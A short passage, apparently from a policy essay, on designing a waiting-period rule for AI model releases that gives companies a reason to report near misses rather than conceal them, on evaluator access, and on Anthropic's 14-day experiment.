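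The rule also needs to give companies a reason to report near misses. Suppose a reported near miss delays the company by 30 days, and a concealed one delays it by 90 days if someone discovers it. Concealment then gives the company a shorter expected delay whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Evaluators inside the company raise that chance, but Mowshowitz reports that laboratories have not given them the full employee-like access the laboratories promised. Until they do, the penalty for concealment would have to be much larger.

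Governments could start with a minimum wait and add the evidence requirement once evaluators and officials had practised on a few models. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could already impose a simple pause with little preparation, whereas there aren't yet enough assessors to carry out risk assessments. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly as this kind of practice. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from the wait, so outsiders would learn more if evaluators could watch how the company decides which research qualifies.
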